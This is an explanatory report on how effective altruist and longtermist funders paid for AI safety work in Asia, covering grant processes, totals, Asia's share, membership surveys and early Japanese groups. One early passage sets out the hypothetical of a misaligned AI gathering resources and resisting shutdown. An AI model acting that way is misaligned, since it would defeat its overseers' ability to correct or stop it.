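# Effective altruist and longtermist funding for AI safety in Asia

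## The funders, the movement and the question of cause

Since the mid-2010s, a small number of philanthropic funders, nearly all American or European, have paid for much of the world's non-commercial work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Most of these funders grew out of effective altruism or are close to it. Some of their money has gone to Asia, for example to a hub for researchers in Singapore, and some has gone to Western organizations that work on Asia, such as a policy lab in Oxford that studies China. Over the same period, a number of Asian scientists and officials have started to describe AI as a danger to human survival. It is harder to determine whether the funding had much to do with this change than to determine how much funding there was.

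### How a movement about charity came to worry about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per unit of money or effort. It took its name around 2011. Its early followers mostly compared charities for the world's poor, asking, for example, how many lives a thousand dollars spent on bed nets would save.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. *Grantmaking*, by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, sets out as a working principle that every individual counts equally, including future people, and that if things go well, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the future.

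The rationalist community is the network around several related blogs and LessWrong, a discussion site that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members wanted to reason better in general, but much of the early writing on AI-caused extinction appeared on these sites.

The worry is that developers may build systems that outperform people at nearly every task without being able to ensure that those systems have the right goals. A system's goals come out of training rather than being programmed directly, and developers have no dependable way to check that they are the intended ones. A very capable system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. If it succeeded, people could permanently lose control or die out. Yudkowsky was making versions of this argument in the early 2000s, and the philosopher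 Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Effective altruists took up AI safety through their usual method of comparing causes. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder in the field, judges causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little money a cause already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). AI safety scores very high on importance under longtermist assumptions, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. In 2015 it also scored well on neglectedness, since hardly anyone was paying for the work. Its weakest score was on tractability. Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledge that cost-effectiveness calculations for single grants are of little use when the goal is to reduce the chance of global catastrophe, and that they rely on qualitative judgement.

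People can support AI safety without being longtermists. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within twenty years has enough reason to support it for the sake of people alive now, and many rationalists make this argument. So "longtermist funder" is a slightly loose label for a funder that gives to AI safety mainly to reduce the risk of global catastrophe or extinction.

### Who pays and who decides

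Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to GiveWell (2017), Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017. Formally, its staff only investigate and recommend grants, while other bodies hold and pay out the money. But the donors also oversee the staff who advise them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a board member of both entities that employ most of the staff.

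Because of this arrangement, anyone tracing money into Asia may find the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust listed as the sender on a grantee's bank statement. This confuses recipients often enough that Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* has an entry on why a grant comes from a "differently-named entity".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Outside evaluators choose most of its grants in a yearly round. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026, so two of the field's best-known funders now draw partly on his fortune. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts his share of that year's main round at $29.03 million out of $63.13 million.

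Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) staff can recommend grants to non-profits in most countries, but not in those the United States has declared foreign adversaries, which include China. Companies are normally eligible only in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, though exceptions are possible on stricter terms.

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from many people, and a small team of managers chose the grants. From 2017 until August 2026 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. It was often the realistic place for a student group or a lone researcher to apply. Its parent body, EA Funds, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, led full-time by Lowe Lundin. The new fund also makes small grants, usually $10,000 to $150,000 according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. As of 1 November 2026, the public database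 listed none of its grants, in Asia or elsewhere.

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises people who give more than $1 million a year. Its staff recommend a grant when at least two of them consider it exceptional, and the donor then decides. Longview also runs its own funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private one, whose managers offer prospective donors of more than $100,000 a report on where the money went.

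Astralis Foundation is the only one of these funders whose stated focus includes Asia. It is a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, and Manifund describes its aims as building AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, alongside work in Europe. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It takes no unsolicited requests, and it publishes no totals on its website, which makes it hard to add up how much funding reached Asia.

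Manifund is the opposite case. Austin Chen founded it in 2023 as a website where people post projects and donors fund them publicly. It also does regranting, which means giving money to an intermediary who chooses the final recipients. Manifund and its donors give budgets of $100,000 or more to individuals whose judgement they trust. Manifund credits the model to the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Regranting is attractive because it draws on local knowledge. *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people have specialised knowledge or personal contacts that let them notice a few good opportunities. A new group in Manila is the sort of opportunity that a foundation in San Francisco would otherwise not hear about.

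### One grant from start to finish

In 2025, SFF's evaluators recommended $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The grant is a useful example because SFF publishes so much about how it makes its funding decisions.

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) starts with a single online form. It goes to about forty people whom SFF calls Speculators, each with a budget, typically $400,000, for quick grants. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, any one of them can approve a request alone, in principle within a week. Approval brings early money and guarantees a place in the main round. A Speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how well their picks later score. The Singapore hub received $30,000 through one of these quick grants.

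Twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, took part in the 2025 round. Each Recommender enters a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn enters his own curves showing how far he wants to defer to each Recommender, and software simulates many ways of dividing the money. The method favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

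According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the hub got $192,000 from the Recommenders on the main track, $29,000 from those on a fairness track, nothing from those on a freedom track, and $116,000 from a simulated Recommender that averages all the others. Because of rounding, these figures add up to $1,000 more than the total of $336,000, which includes the early $30,000. Of that total, $36,000 was a matching pledge, payable only if the hub raised the same amount elsewhere by 31 March 2026. The other $300,000 did not have this condition.

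Tallinn makes the final adjustments and can drop a grant that proves too awkward to complete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not pay out grants itself. Money for a charity usually comes from a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants) after legal checks. SFF staff say this typically takes about 20 business days, but warn that the checks can add one to three months.

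In this case the money went to Impact Academy Limited, the hub's fiscal sponsor (an organisation with charitable status that receives money on behalf of a project without it). A search for Singaporean charities among the recipients' names could therefore miss the grant. Fiscal sponsorship can make direct grants (paid to a recipient in the Asian country concerned) hard to tell apart from indirect funding (paid to a body elsewhere that works in or on that country), because the project and the payee can be in different places.

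The circle of funders and grantees is also small. Lundin, now at the Transformative AI Fund, co-founded an organisation called Impact Academy, apparently the same one. Lundin also once led AI grantmaking at Astralis, which lists the Singapore hub as a grantee. These ties are not improper, but they mean that a new funder's support for an Asian group may not be an independent endorsement.

The last step is the public listing. The 2025 list records recommendations, some of which might never become grants, and SFF generally does not track what grantees do afterwards.

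At Coefficient Giving, an employee usually approaches the grantee first. An investigation of one to three months follows, which takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Senior staff approve the grant, and then an outside partner runs its own legal checks and pays the grantee. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* reports that more than 99.5% of grants with staff approval end up funded, so in practice staff approval decides the outcome. In 2024, the median wait for payment was 40 days for non-profits outside the United States and 22 days for those inside.

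Open Philanthropy long ago stopped writing in detail about every grant and posts basic facts instead. Its database is also incomplete. Manifund found that a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 was missing, so the absence of a $50,000 grant to a group in Delhi or Seoul is weak evidence that nobody made one. For grants on its own platform, Manifund publishes who chose the grant, who received it, the amount and the reasons.

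### Two ways of talking about AI risk

The question of cause makes sense only once the different kinds of concern about AI are distinguished. Extinction-risk framing presents AI as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Chinese and Western scientists used this framing in a joint statement from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, warning of catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within their lifetimes. They called for red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval.

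Responsible-AI framing presents the risk as harm from systems in use, such as bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and unreliability. For example, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, asks companies to make automated decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and to keep AI systems centred on people. A bank that uses software to turn down loans could follow all of this advice without considering whether AI might end humanity.

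The funders lean heavily towards concern about extinction. In its 2026 call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) quotes the expert statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". But SFF also runs a fairness track, which funded the Singapore hub's $29,000 grant, so a grant from a longtermist funder does not prove that the recipient talks about extinction. A worse problem is that applicants can write to match a funder's published priorities, so their applications may be a poor guide to what they believed before applying.

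### Money first, concern first, or neither

There are three ways a country could have come to have both longtermist grants and people who publicly worry about extinction from AI.

Funding may have produced the concern about extinction from AI. Funders pay for field-building, meaning the courses, fellowships, events, offices and groups that bring people into AI safety work, and people who would otherwise have worked on something else may come out of it worried about extinction. If so, the grants should come before the concern, and the concern should be strongest among people who went through funded programmes. Coefficient Giving makes a related claim about itself, that it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015. The claim appears in an announcement aimed partly at new donors, and it covers researchers and organisations worldwide, so it does not show what people in Tokyo or Bangalore believed before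 the money came.

Or the concern may have come first, since funders look for people who already share their worries and pay them to do more about them. This is quite likely given how grants are made. Coefficient Giving's staff seek out promising grantees, and Longview's start from a longlist that their expert network helps draw up. Funded people would then be unusually worried even if no grant had changed anyone's mind. A correlation between funding and concern is therefore almost no evidence, on its own, of which caused the other. A record of what recipients said before they were funded would help.

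The remaining possibility is that something else produced both the funding and the concern. The obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made strong AI easier to imagine for donors and everyone else at once. In that case, concern should rise at about the same time in places with and without grants.

These accounts can all be partly true, even of one person. A student in Manila might start worrying after using a chatbot, find a funded course, and then get a salary to work on the problem. The student was worried before any funding arrived, but the funding may well have turned that worry into an organisation. EA Funds makes a similar case for its new fund, saying that the field has plenty of ways to train people but too few organisations to employ them, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all.

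If a scientist warned of extinction in print before any grant reached the country, the idea did not come from a local grant. It may still have come from LessWrong, which anyone in Asia with an internet connection and good English could read for free.

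## How grants and members were spread across countries

Coefficient Giving's public lists show $409.3 million in 2025 grants from the two funds that cover AI and related catastrophic risks. Manifund estimated in its November 2026 bulletin that Longview Philanthropy had moved about $60 million in the same year, and that other funders had moved less. Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to roughly $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. The amount that reached Asia therefore depends heavily on one American funder's choices.

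| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |
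| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |

Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences, which mostly supports academic research. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation aren't really part of the longtermist circle, although Zhang sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences.

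### What the totals leave out and what they count twice

The gaps in Coefficient Giving's database are large enough to affect its yearly total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, but the list for the main AI fund shows only $324.3 million. Some field-building grants may be listed under the other fund, which would explain part of the difference. But Manifund found more grants missing besides the $160 million one, including more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an American AI safety lab, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

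The lists also change after they are published. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for the smaller of the two funds fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of grants across the movement, thought the database might then have lacked as much as half of the year's spending on catastrophic risks. Some of that gap has probably closed, since the funder keeps adding back-dated grants.

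Public records also omit some small grants, the kind a new group in Asia would be most likely to get. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database leaves out about 123 grants worth $4.9 million in total, roughly one in seven of all its grants.

Regranting, by contrast, can inflate the totals. When Open Philanthropy gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which then gave it to a researcher, both funders' totals could include the same dollars. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* warns of this overlap. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's website, so close to 30% of Manifund's total for the year may also be counted in AISTOF's row of the table. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact could also lead to double counting, because BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, now makes its own grants. Manifund doubts that double counting changes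 the overall picture, which seems right for the world total. It could still badly distort a small regional figure, because a $200,000 project that appears in three lists would be counted as $600,000.

Multi-year grants cause a smaller problem. Open Philanthropy's $11 million for a research centre at Berkeley covered five years, but *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts it in 2021.

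Manifund has tried to record all of this funding in one database, Trace. By November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. *Announcing Trace* describes how users can look up an organisation or funder, or break the money down by cause, but mentions no breakdown by country. Manifund cautions that AI software assigned most of the cause labels, and that sums for funders who report nothing are guesses. For AISTOF, Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

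### Three ways to place a grant on a map

If a foundation in San Francisco pays a charity in London to hold a conference in Tokyo about Chinese regulation, the grant is British by the recipient's location, Japanese by place of work and Chinese by subject. Classifying grants by the recipient's location includes direct grants to Asian organizations but leaves out funding that goes through organizations elsewhere, which counts as Asian only by place of work or subject.

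Real grants are about as awkward as the invented one.

| Grant | Amount | Recipient's seat | Place of work | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate to DotAsia Foundation, for AI Safety Asia | $110,000 | Asia | Asia | AI in Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Singapore AI Safety Hub | $336,000 | Unclear, since a sponsor took the money | Singapore | AI safety in general |
| Open Philanthropy to Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 | United States | Several countries | International cooperation on AI |
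| Several funders to FAR.AI | over $30M | United States | Mostly the West, with some events in Asia | AI safety in general |
| Open Philanthropy to Albright Stonebridge Group | $1M | United States | Probably South Korea | Korean foreign aid |
| Open Philanthropy to Osaka University | $2.5M | Japan | Japan | Reproductive biology |

The grant to DotAsia Foundation is the only AI grant in the table that counts as Asian on every test. The funder was Luminate, a non-longtermist foundation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* lists the grant under "Information Ecosystems", a category more closely related to misinformation than to extinction risk.

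The Safe AI Forum is a typical case of indirect funding. It describes itself as a US charity that fosters coordination between states and other parties in the most important AI jurisdictions, and its main programme is a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* lists two grants to it, totalling $1,167,513, for work on AI policy. Counting by the recipient's location would place all of this money in the United States, while counting by subject could place a good part of it in China, though there is no obvious way to say how much.

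Funding for FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, is even harder to assign to a country. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it planned to expand its Alignment Workshop from two events a year to three and to reach new regions, including Asia. A single workshop in Asia counts as activity in the region, but it doesn't justify counting the whole $30 million as Asian funding. Without a budget for each event, the Asian share can only be recorded as small and unknown.

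Counting grants by where the recipient is based is the most reliable method, because databases at least name the recipient. It misses projects with foreign sponsors, as well as foreign organizations that do most of their work in the region. Counting by subject easily includes too much. For example, much American writing on AI policy discusses China, but few people would call a grant for a Washington think tank's paper Asian funding.

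### Asia's share of the money

Manifund's bulletin gives no regional totals, so an estimate has to start from the grant lists. For a rough sample, this section uses three sets of 25 consecutive grants from Open Philanthropy's database, dating from around 2023, around the start of 2024 and mid-2025. Of the 75 grants, 15 are listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Another 12 are listed under global catastrophic risks, most of them for field-building. These 27 grants total $18.1 million.

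None of the grants in this sample went to an organisation in Asia, and none has an Asian country or the region in its title. Most went to the United States and Britain. Open Philanthropy also gave $390,155 for an AI fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and $652,465 to Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students, which brought Latin America's total in the sample to just over $1 million for work of this kind.

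The true share could be above zero even though none of the 27 grants went to Asia. If 3% of such grants had gone there, a random sample of 27 would include none of them 44% of the time. If 10% had, this would happen about 6% of the time. The sample therefore makes a share much above a tenth unlikely, but it is weak evidence about smaller shares. It is also not random, since neighbouring entries in a database can come from the same few months, and it counts grants, though dollars matter more.

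In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the $336,000 for the Singapore hub was 1.0% of the $34.33 million that evaluators recommended. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the round at 86%, so the hub received about 1.1% of the AI money. Asia's share is at least that much, because other recipients may also work there under names that do not reveal it.

Astralis is the largest uncertainty. It gave out a little over $30 million in its first 18 months and publishes no split by region. Even if all of that money had gone to Asia in 2025, it would have made up only about 5% of the world total for the year. The true share must be lower, because Astralis's known grantees include the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva.

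Direct grants to Asia made up perhaps 1% of the world total in 2025, or about $6 million, though the amount could easily have been as low as $2 million or as high as $18 million. Including indirect funding might double or triple the share, depending mostly on how much Western work on China one counts.

This estimate leaves out one set of grants because nobody has published enough detail to divide it by country. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1,766,000 for translating material on effective altruism, existential risk and rationality out of English. The recipients include EA Japan, Effective Altruism Việt Nam, and individuals translating into Korean, Hindi and Japanese. The list covers fifteen languages, four of which (Japanese, Vietnamese, Korean and Hindi) are from East, South-East or South Asia. If every language had received the same amount, those four would have received about $470,000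 in total, but a group with staff probably got more than a single translator.

The list does not include Chinese, a striking gap given how many of the world's AI researchers read it, and Open Philanthropy gives no reason for the omission. The translation grants bear more directly than most on whether foreign money spread concern about AI, because they paid for the arguments to appear in Asian languages. Open Philanthropy described their purpose as growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk. The grants alone do not show how many people read the translations or changed their minds after reading them.

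### The same funder's other work in Asia

Ten of the Open Philanthropy grants in the sample concerned Asia, and they totalled $41.1 million. All ten were among the 48 grants unrelated to AI or catastrophic risk in general, rather than the 27 for AI and catastrophic risk. If cause had made no difference to location, the chance of this would have been less than 1 in 100.

Most of that money was a single grant of $33.4 million to Evidence Action, a Washington charity, to expand water chlorination in India. The grant was almost as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's worldwide round for 2025, and about a hundred times as large as the Singapore hub's grant from that round. Open Philanthropy separately gave Evidence Action about $9.2 million for iron and folic acid supplements in India.

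Some of the health and air-quality money went directly to Asian organisations. The Center for Study of Science, Technology and Policy in Bangalore, for example, received $2 million for work on air pollution. Open Philanthropy also had a South Asian Air Quality programme with its own budget heading. The sample contains no comparable programme for AI in any part of Asia.

Animal welfare funding looks similar. Open Philanthropy gave $650,000 to the Environment & Animal Society of Taiwan in 2025 and had earlier given $164,000 to Animal Alliance Asia. It also gave Sinergia Animal $3.3 million over two years for corporate campaigns in South-East Asia and Latin America, and it lists a 2024 grant to World Animal Protection for farm animals in Asia.

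The funder therefore had staff who could find, check and pay Asian organisations. It even funded policy advocacy there, giving $1 million to Albright Stonebridge Group, an American consultancy, to influence South Korea's foreign aid. Legal trouble and distance cannot be the main reasons for the lack of AI grants, at least outside China.

The nature of the causes probably explains much of this pattern. A charity that treats drinking water has to work where the water is unsafe, and a campaign for hens in Taiwan needs people there. An AI safety researcher can in principle work anywhere, and everyone is supposed to benefit if the work succeeds. A funder comparing researchers in Jakarta and Berkeley has no reason to prefer the one in Jakarta, and the one in Berkeley is likely to have better contacts at the leading AI companies. This is a reason to expect even a funder with no bias against Asia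 to make few AI grants there. Policy work is an exception, because a government in Tokyo or Delhi will usually want to hear from people who know the country.

### Why funders say they gave where they did

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grants, gave one explanation around the end of 2024. He thought local funders were more appropriate for some types of policy organisation outside the United States. He also said that Open Philanthropy lacked the money, staff and knowledge to do everything, and often turned down good projects because another funder suited them better.

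This advice is politically sensible, because a think tank in Seoul that depends on a Facebook co-founder's fortune will have trouble looking independent. But it works only where local funders exist, and Manifund's bulletin profiles thirteen funders without placing any of them in Asia. The advice also covers only policy groups, so it does not explain the lack of grants for technical research or student courses.

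By late 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, had spent about $1.4 million on paid staff for local groups. European groups received 89.5% of the funded positions, North American groups 9.6%, and Australian groups nearly all of the rest. Asian groups received none, although the Centre had made a smaller general grant to a group in India. An anonymous critic blamed the imbalance on grantmakers' reliance on people they already knew. The Centre replied that the movement had begun in Britain and America and spread first to places with close ties to them, so more good opportunities existed there.

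Both can be right. Groups with paid organisers grow and come to a funder's notice, which helps them win the next grant, while a volunteer group in Manila has to get noticed without paid organisers. The Centre accepted that good opportunities existed elsewhere and said it wanted grantmakers to look for them more actively.

Some funders explicitly restrict their support to certain countries. Mercor, which sells AI training data, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026 that is open only to applicants in the United States and Britain. NVIDIA pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain. The Berlin-based Global Technology Risk Foundation, however, opened a fund with no geographic focus in September 2026. The fund has €50 million from the investor Jan Beckers to spend over three to seven years.

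### From the FTX collapse to the expansion of 2026

Until late 2022, funding for new projects was fairly easy to get. Funders were willing to pay for experiments, partly to find out what worked, and people in countries with no AI safety field started courses and talent searches. Many presented AI as one of several longtermist causes, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was the best-known donor in effective altruism after Moskovitz and Tuna. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that many promised grants would never be paid. Other funders slowed down while they worked out what had happened.

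The collapse seems to have hit organisers in poorer countries especially hard. Their projects were often experimental, and they were less able to go months without pay. Some had taken other jobs by the time new funding arrived. The scandal also hurt the reputation of anything linked to effective altruism. In India, as in Brazil and Mexico, some professors warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. This account relies on organisers' recollections, and nobody appears to have counted the projects that closed.

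Attention returned quickly after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT had already made the subject familiar. Organisers no longer needed a long philosophical introduction before talking about extreme risks.

*Historical EA funding data* describes a steady fall in grantmaking across the effective altruism movement after 2022, although Jacco later added data that changed some of the conclusions. Between 2022 and 2024, grants for longtermist causes fell by about 13% and grants for building the movement fell by about 21%. The drop in movement-building grants is more relevant to national groups in Asia, which usually apply for that kind of funding.

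Funding for AI safety then grew faster than funding for other causes. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on it in 2023. By Coefficient Giving's count, commitments to technical safety, security and field-building were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The 2023 figure comes from a separate count with different boundaries, so the increase from 2023 to 2024 may be smaller than it appears, but the later growth is clear. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount.

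Small groups do not automatically benefit when total funding grows. The Long-Term Future Fund, which suited them best, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Grants from Coefficient Giving's new programme for founders start at $200,000, a large sum for a reading group in Hanoi to request. BlueDot now fills part of the gap. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year, and it decides on its smallest awards in about five days. An organiser in Asia who knows where to apply can now get a $5,000 grant more easily than in 2023.

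### Astralis and the case for funding Asia

Astralis Foundation, whose stated focus includes Asia, began in 2024 with the backing of one wealthy European donor and expected to give $15–45 million in its first year. It raised and gave out a little over $30 million in 18 months, which is a little over $20 million a year and in the lower half of the expected range.

Astralis Foundation's main vehicle is a pooled fund called Shared Horizons. *AI Governance Fund Lead*, an early advertisement for someone to run the fund, says that the pilot raised $5.8 million from five donors and gave it to 11 organisations. The new hire would concentrate on European and Chinese policy, make grants of between $50,000 and more than $2 million, and aim to give away $15 million the following year. Astralis also wanted to become the leading funder of international AI governance from outside the United States within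 three years.

According to the advertisement, Europe and China will strongly influence how the world develops AI but have little charitable money and expertise relative to their importance. It also says that "European capital commands a premium" there, meaning that a Chinese or European policy group may be able to accept money from a funder in Stockholm that it would have to refuse from one in San Francisco. Muehlhauser observed much the same about foreign policy groups and concluded that Open Philanthropy should often leave them to other funders, a role Astralis was founded to fill.

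By 2026 Astralis Foundation had widened its focus. In a later advertisement, it listed Asia, "particularly China and Singapore", among its priority areas, alongside European AI policy, field-building, middle powers and public communication. According to a job posting from August 2026, it had mobilised more than $60 million that year, was aiming for about $100 million by the end of December, and planned to make $100 million in grants in 2027.

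"Mobilised" can cover pledges and money raised but not yet granted, and Asia is only one of several priorities. If a quarter of that $100 million went to the region in 2027, it would still be about four times the estimate above for all direct grants to Asia in 2025, though some of it would surely go to Western organisations that work on China.

### Where effective altruists live

The best evidence on the size of the effective altruism movement in each country is a survey that the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. It is voluntary, so it counts only members who chose to answer. In Jamie Elsey and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. South-East Asia, Africa and the Middle East had few respondents or none.

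No complete country counts for Asia are public, but the published shares limit how large the Asian total could be. The "rest of the world" includes Canada (4.8%) and Australia (3.9%), which leaves about 11% for Asia, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and New Zealand. Moss also noted that low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the whole sample, and that Brazil, India, China and the Philippines supplied about half of those. India, China and the Philippines together therefore had less than 3.5%. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan share the rest of that 11% with New Zealand, Israel and others.

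A reasonable guess is that Asia as a whole had about 5% of the movement's members. This fits with an older count by Rethink Priorities, which surveyed 146 local groups in March 2019 and found 7% of them, or about ten, in Asia. If this guess and the one for funding are about right, Asia's share of members was roughly five times its share of the movement's AI safety money. That would suggest that a shortage of interested people was not the only reason Asia received few grants. It would not by itself show unfairness, since funders don't try to pay members equally.

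Several things could push the 5% up or down. Most effective altruist writing is in English, so people who read mainly Japanese or Chinese may never hear of the survey. An Indian researcher who has moved to London counts as British by residence, and 34.1% of British respondents were originally from another country. Nearly everyone in a small local group may respond if its leader urges them to, while few people in a larger community elsewhere do. In many countries, 40–80% of respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 21.9% in the United States. Where there are few members, most responses may come from one group's mailing list.

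Dividing by population makes the numbers worse. *Number of EAs per capita by country* (OscarD, 2024) did this with data from 2022, leaving out countries with fewer than 25 respondents. A commenter then calculated averages of 4.03 effective altruists per million people in the English-speaking members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2.96 in its other members.

In Singapore, which has about six million people, a few respondents can change such rates substantially. Twelve respondents would mean 2 per million, and eighteen would mean 3, enough to move the country from below the average for non-English-speaking OECD members to just above it. Random variation alone would typically change a count of twelve by three or four from one survey to the next. Moss notes that some countries went from the top ten to no respondents within a year. In India, by contrast, the rate would be low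 even if the community were large. The country has more than 1.4 billion people, so a thousand effective altruists, a very large national community by this movement's standards, would come to less than one per million.

The absolute numbers in Asia are small. China had more than ten respondents in the survey Rethink Priorities reported in 2020, which is the closest thing to a published count for any Asian country. With numbers this small, two or three people moving between countries can look like a national trend.

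Another commenter on OscarD's post found that income per head explained most of the variation between countries. One reader took this to mean that local growth depends on access to donors. That may be part of the explanation, but richer countries also have more university students with spare time and good English. Estonia has far more effective altruists per head than its income would predict. It is also home to the donor Jaan Tallinn, but a commenter who had helped organise the Estonian community until 2022 said that, as far as they knew, he had not given significant sums directly to build it. Another organiser attributed the community's size to a few active people early on and to getting members to fill out the survey.

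## Japan: volunteer groups beside a funded state institute

About a hundred people in Japan belong to AI safety groups, which in 2026 had about two and a half paid full-time posts between them. Japan also has a government-backed AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose latest budget supplement was $56 million. These figures come from Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, who spent about 120 hours on the finances and grant applications of Japanese groups and published an appeal to foreign donors in 2026. He calls the figures estimates by an interested party.

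### From study groups to a conference in Oxford

Officials and academics in Japan were discussing AI policy before any of these groups existed. The communications ministry drafted guidelines for AI research in 2017, with help from Koichi Takahashi of the national research institute RIKEN, and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI followed in 2019. But Takahashi (2024) noted in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* that the discussion stayed mostly on bias, privacy, copyright and false information, with relatively little attention to long-term risks. He also saw few Japanese researchers in AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend.

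According to Koskinen, people interested in AI safety began to meet in 2018, though not regularly. That year, Takahashi, a senior Japanese scientist, wrote a paper on possible futures for machine intelligence, years before the grants described below. In one of its scenarios, a single superintelligent system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. This idea is familiar from *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which probably influenced the paper.

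Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who had worked on self-driving vehicles, started AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. He knew of no one else in Japan inclined to work on the subject, though there were others, which suggests how little English-speaking newcomers and Japanese researchers knew of each other. He paid the costs himself because visa problems kept him from seeking grants. In its first year, AI Safety Tokyo held 47 weekly study groups, with seven people at a typical meeting and 52 different people over the year. Yudkowsky gave one of the guest lectures. Rogers later offered the year's work on Manifund as an impact certificate, which lets donors pay for a project after it has succeeded, but he received no bids.

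The Japan Alignment Conference took place in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Its hosts were Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Japanese AI company led by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai. Research in Japan and the West had progressed mostly independently, according to the conference website. According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, 27 people came from Japan and 21 from the West, and another 17 took part online.

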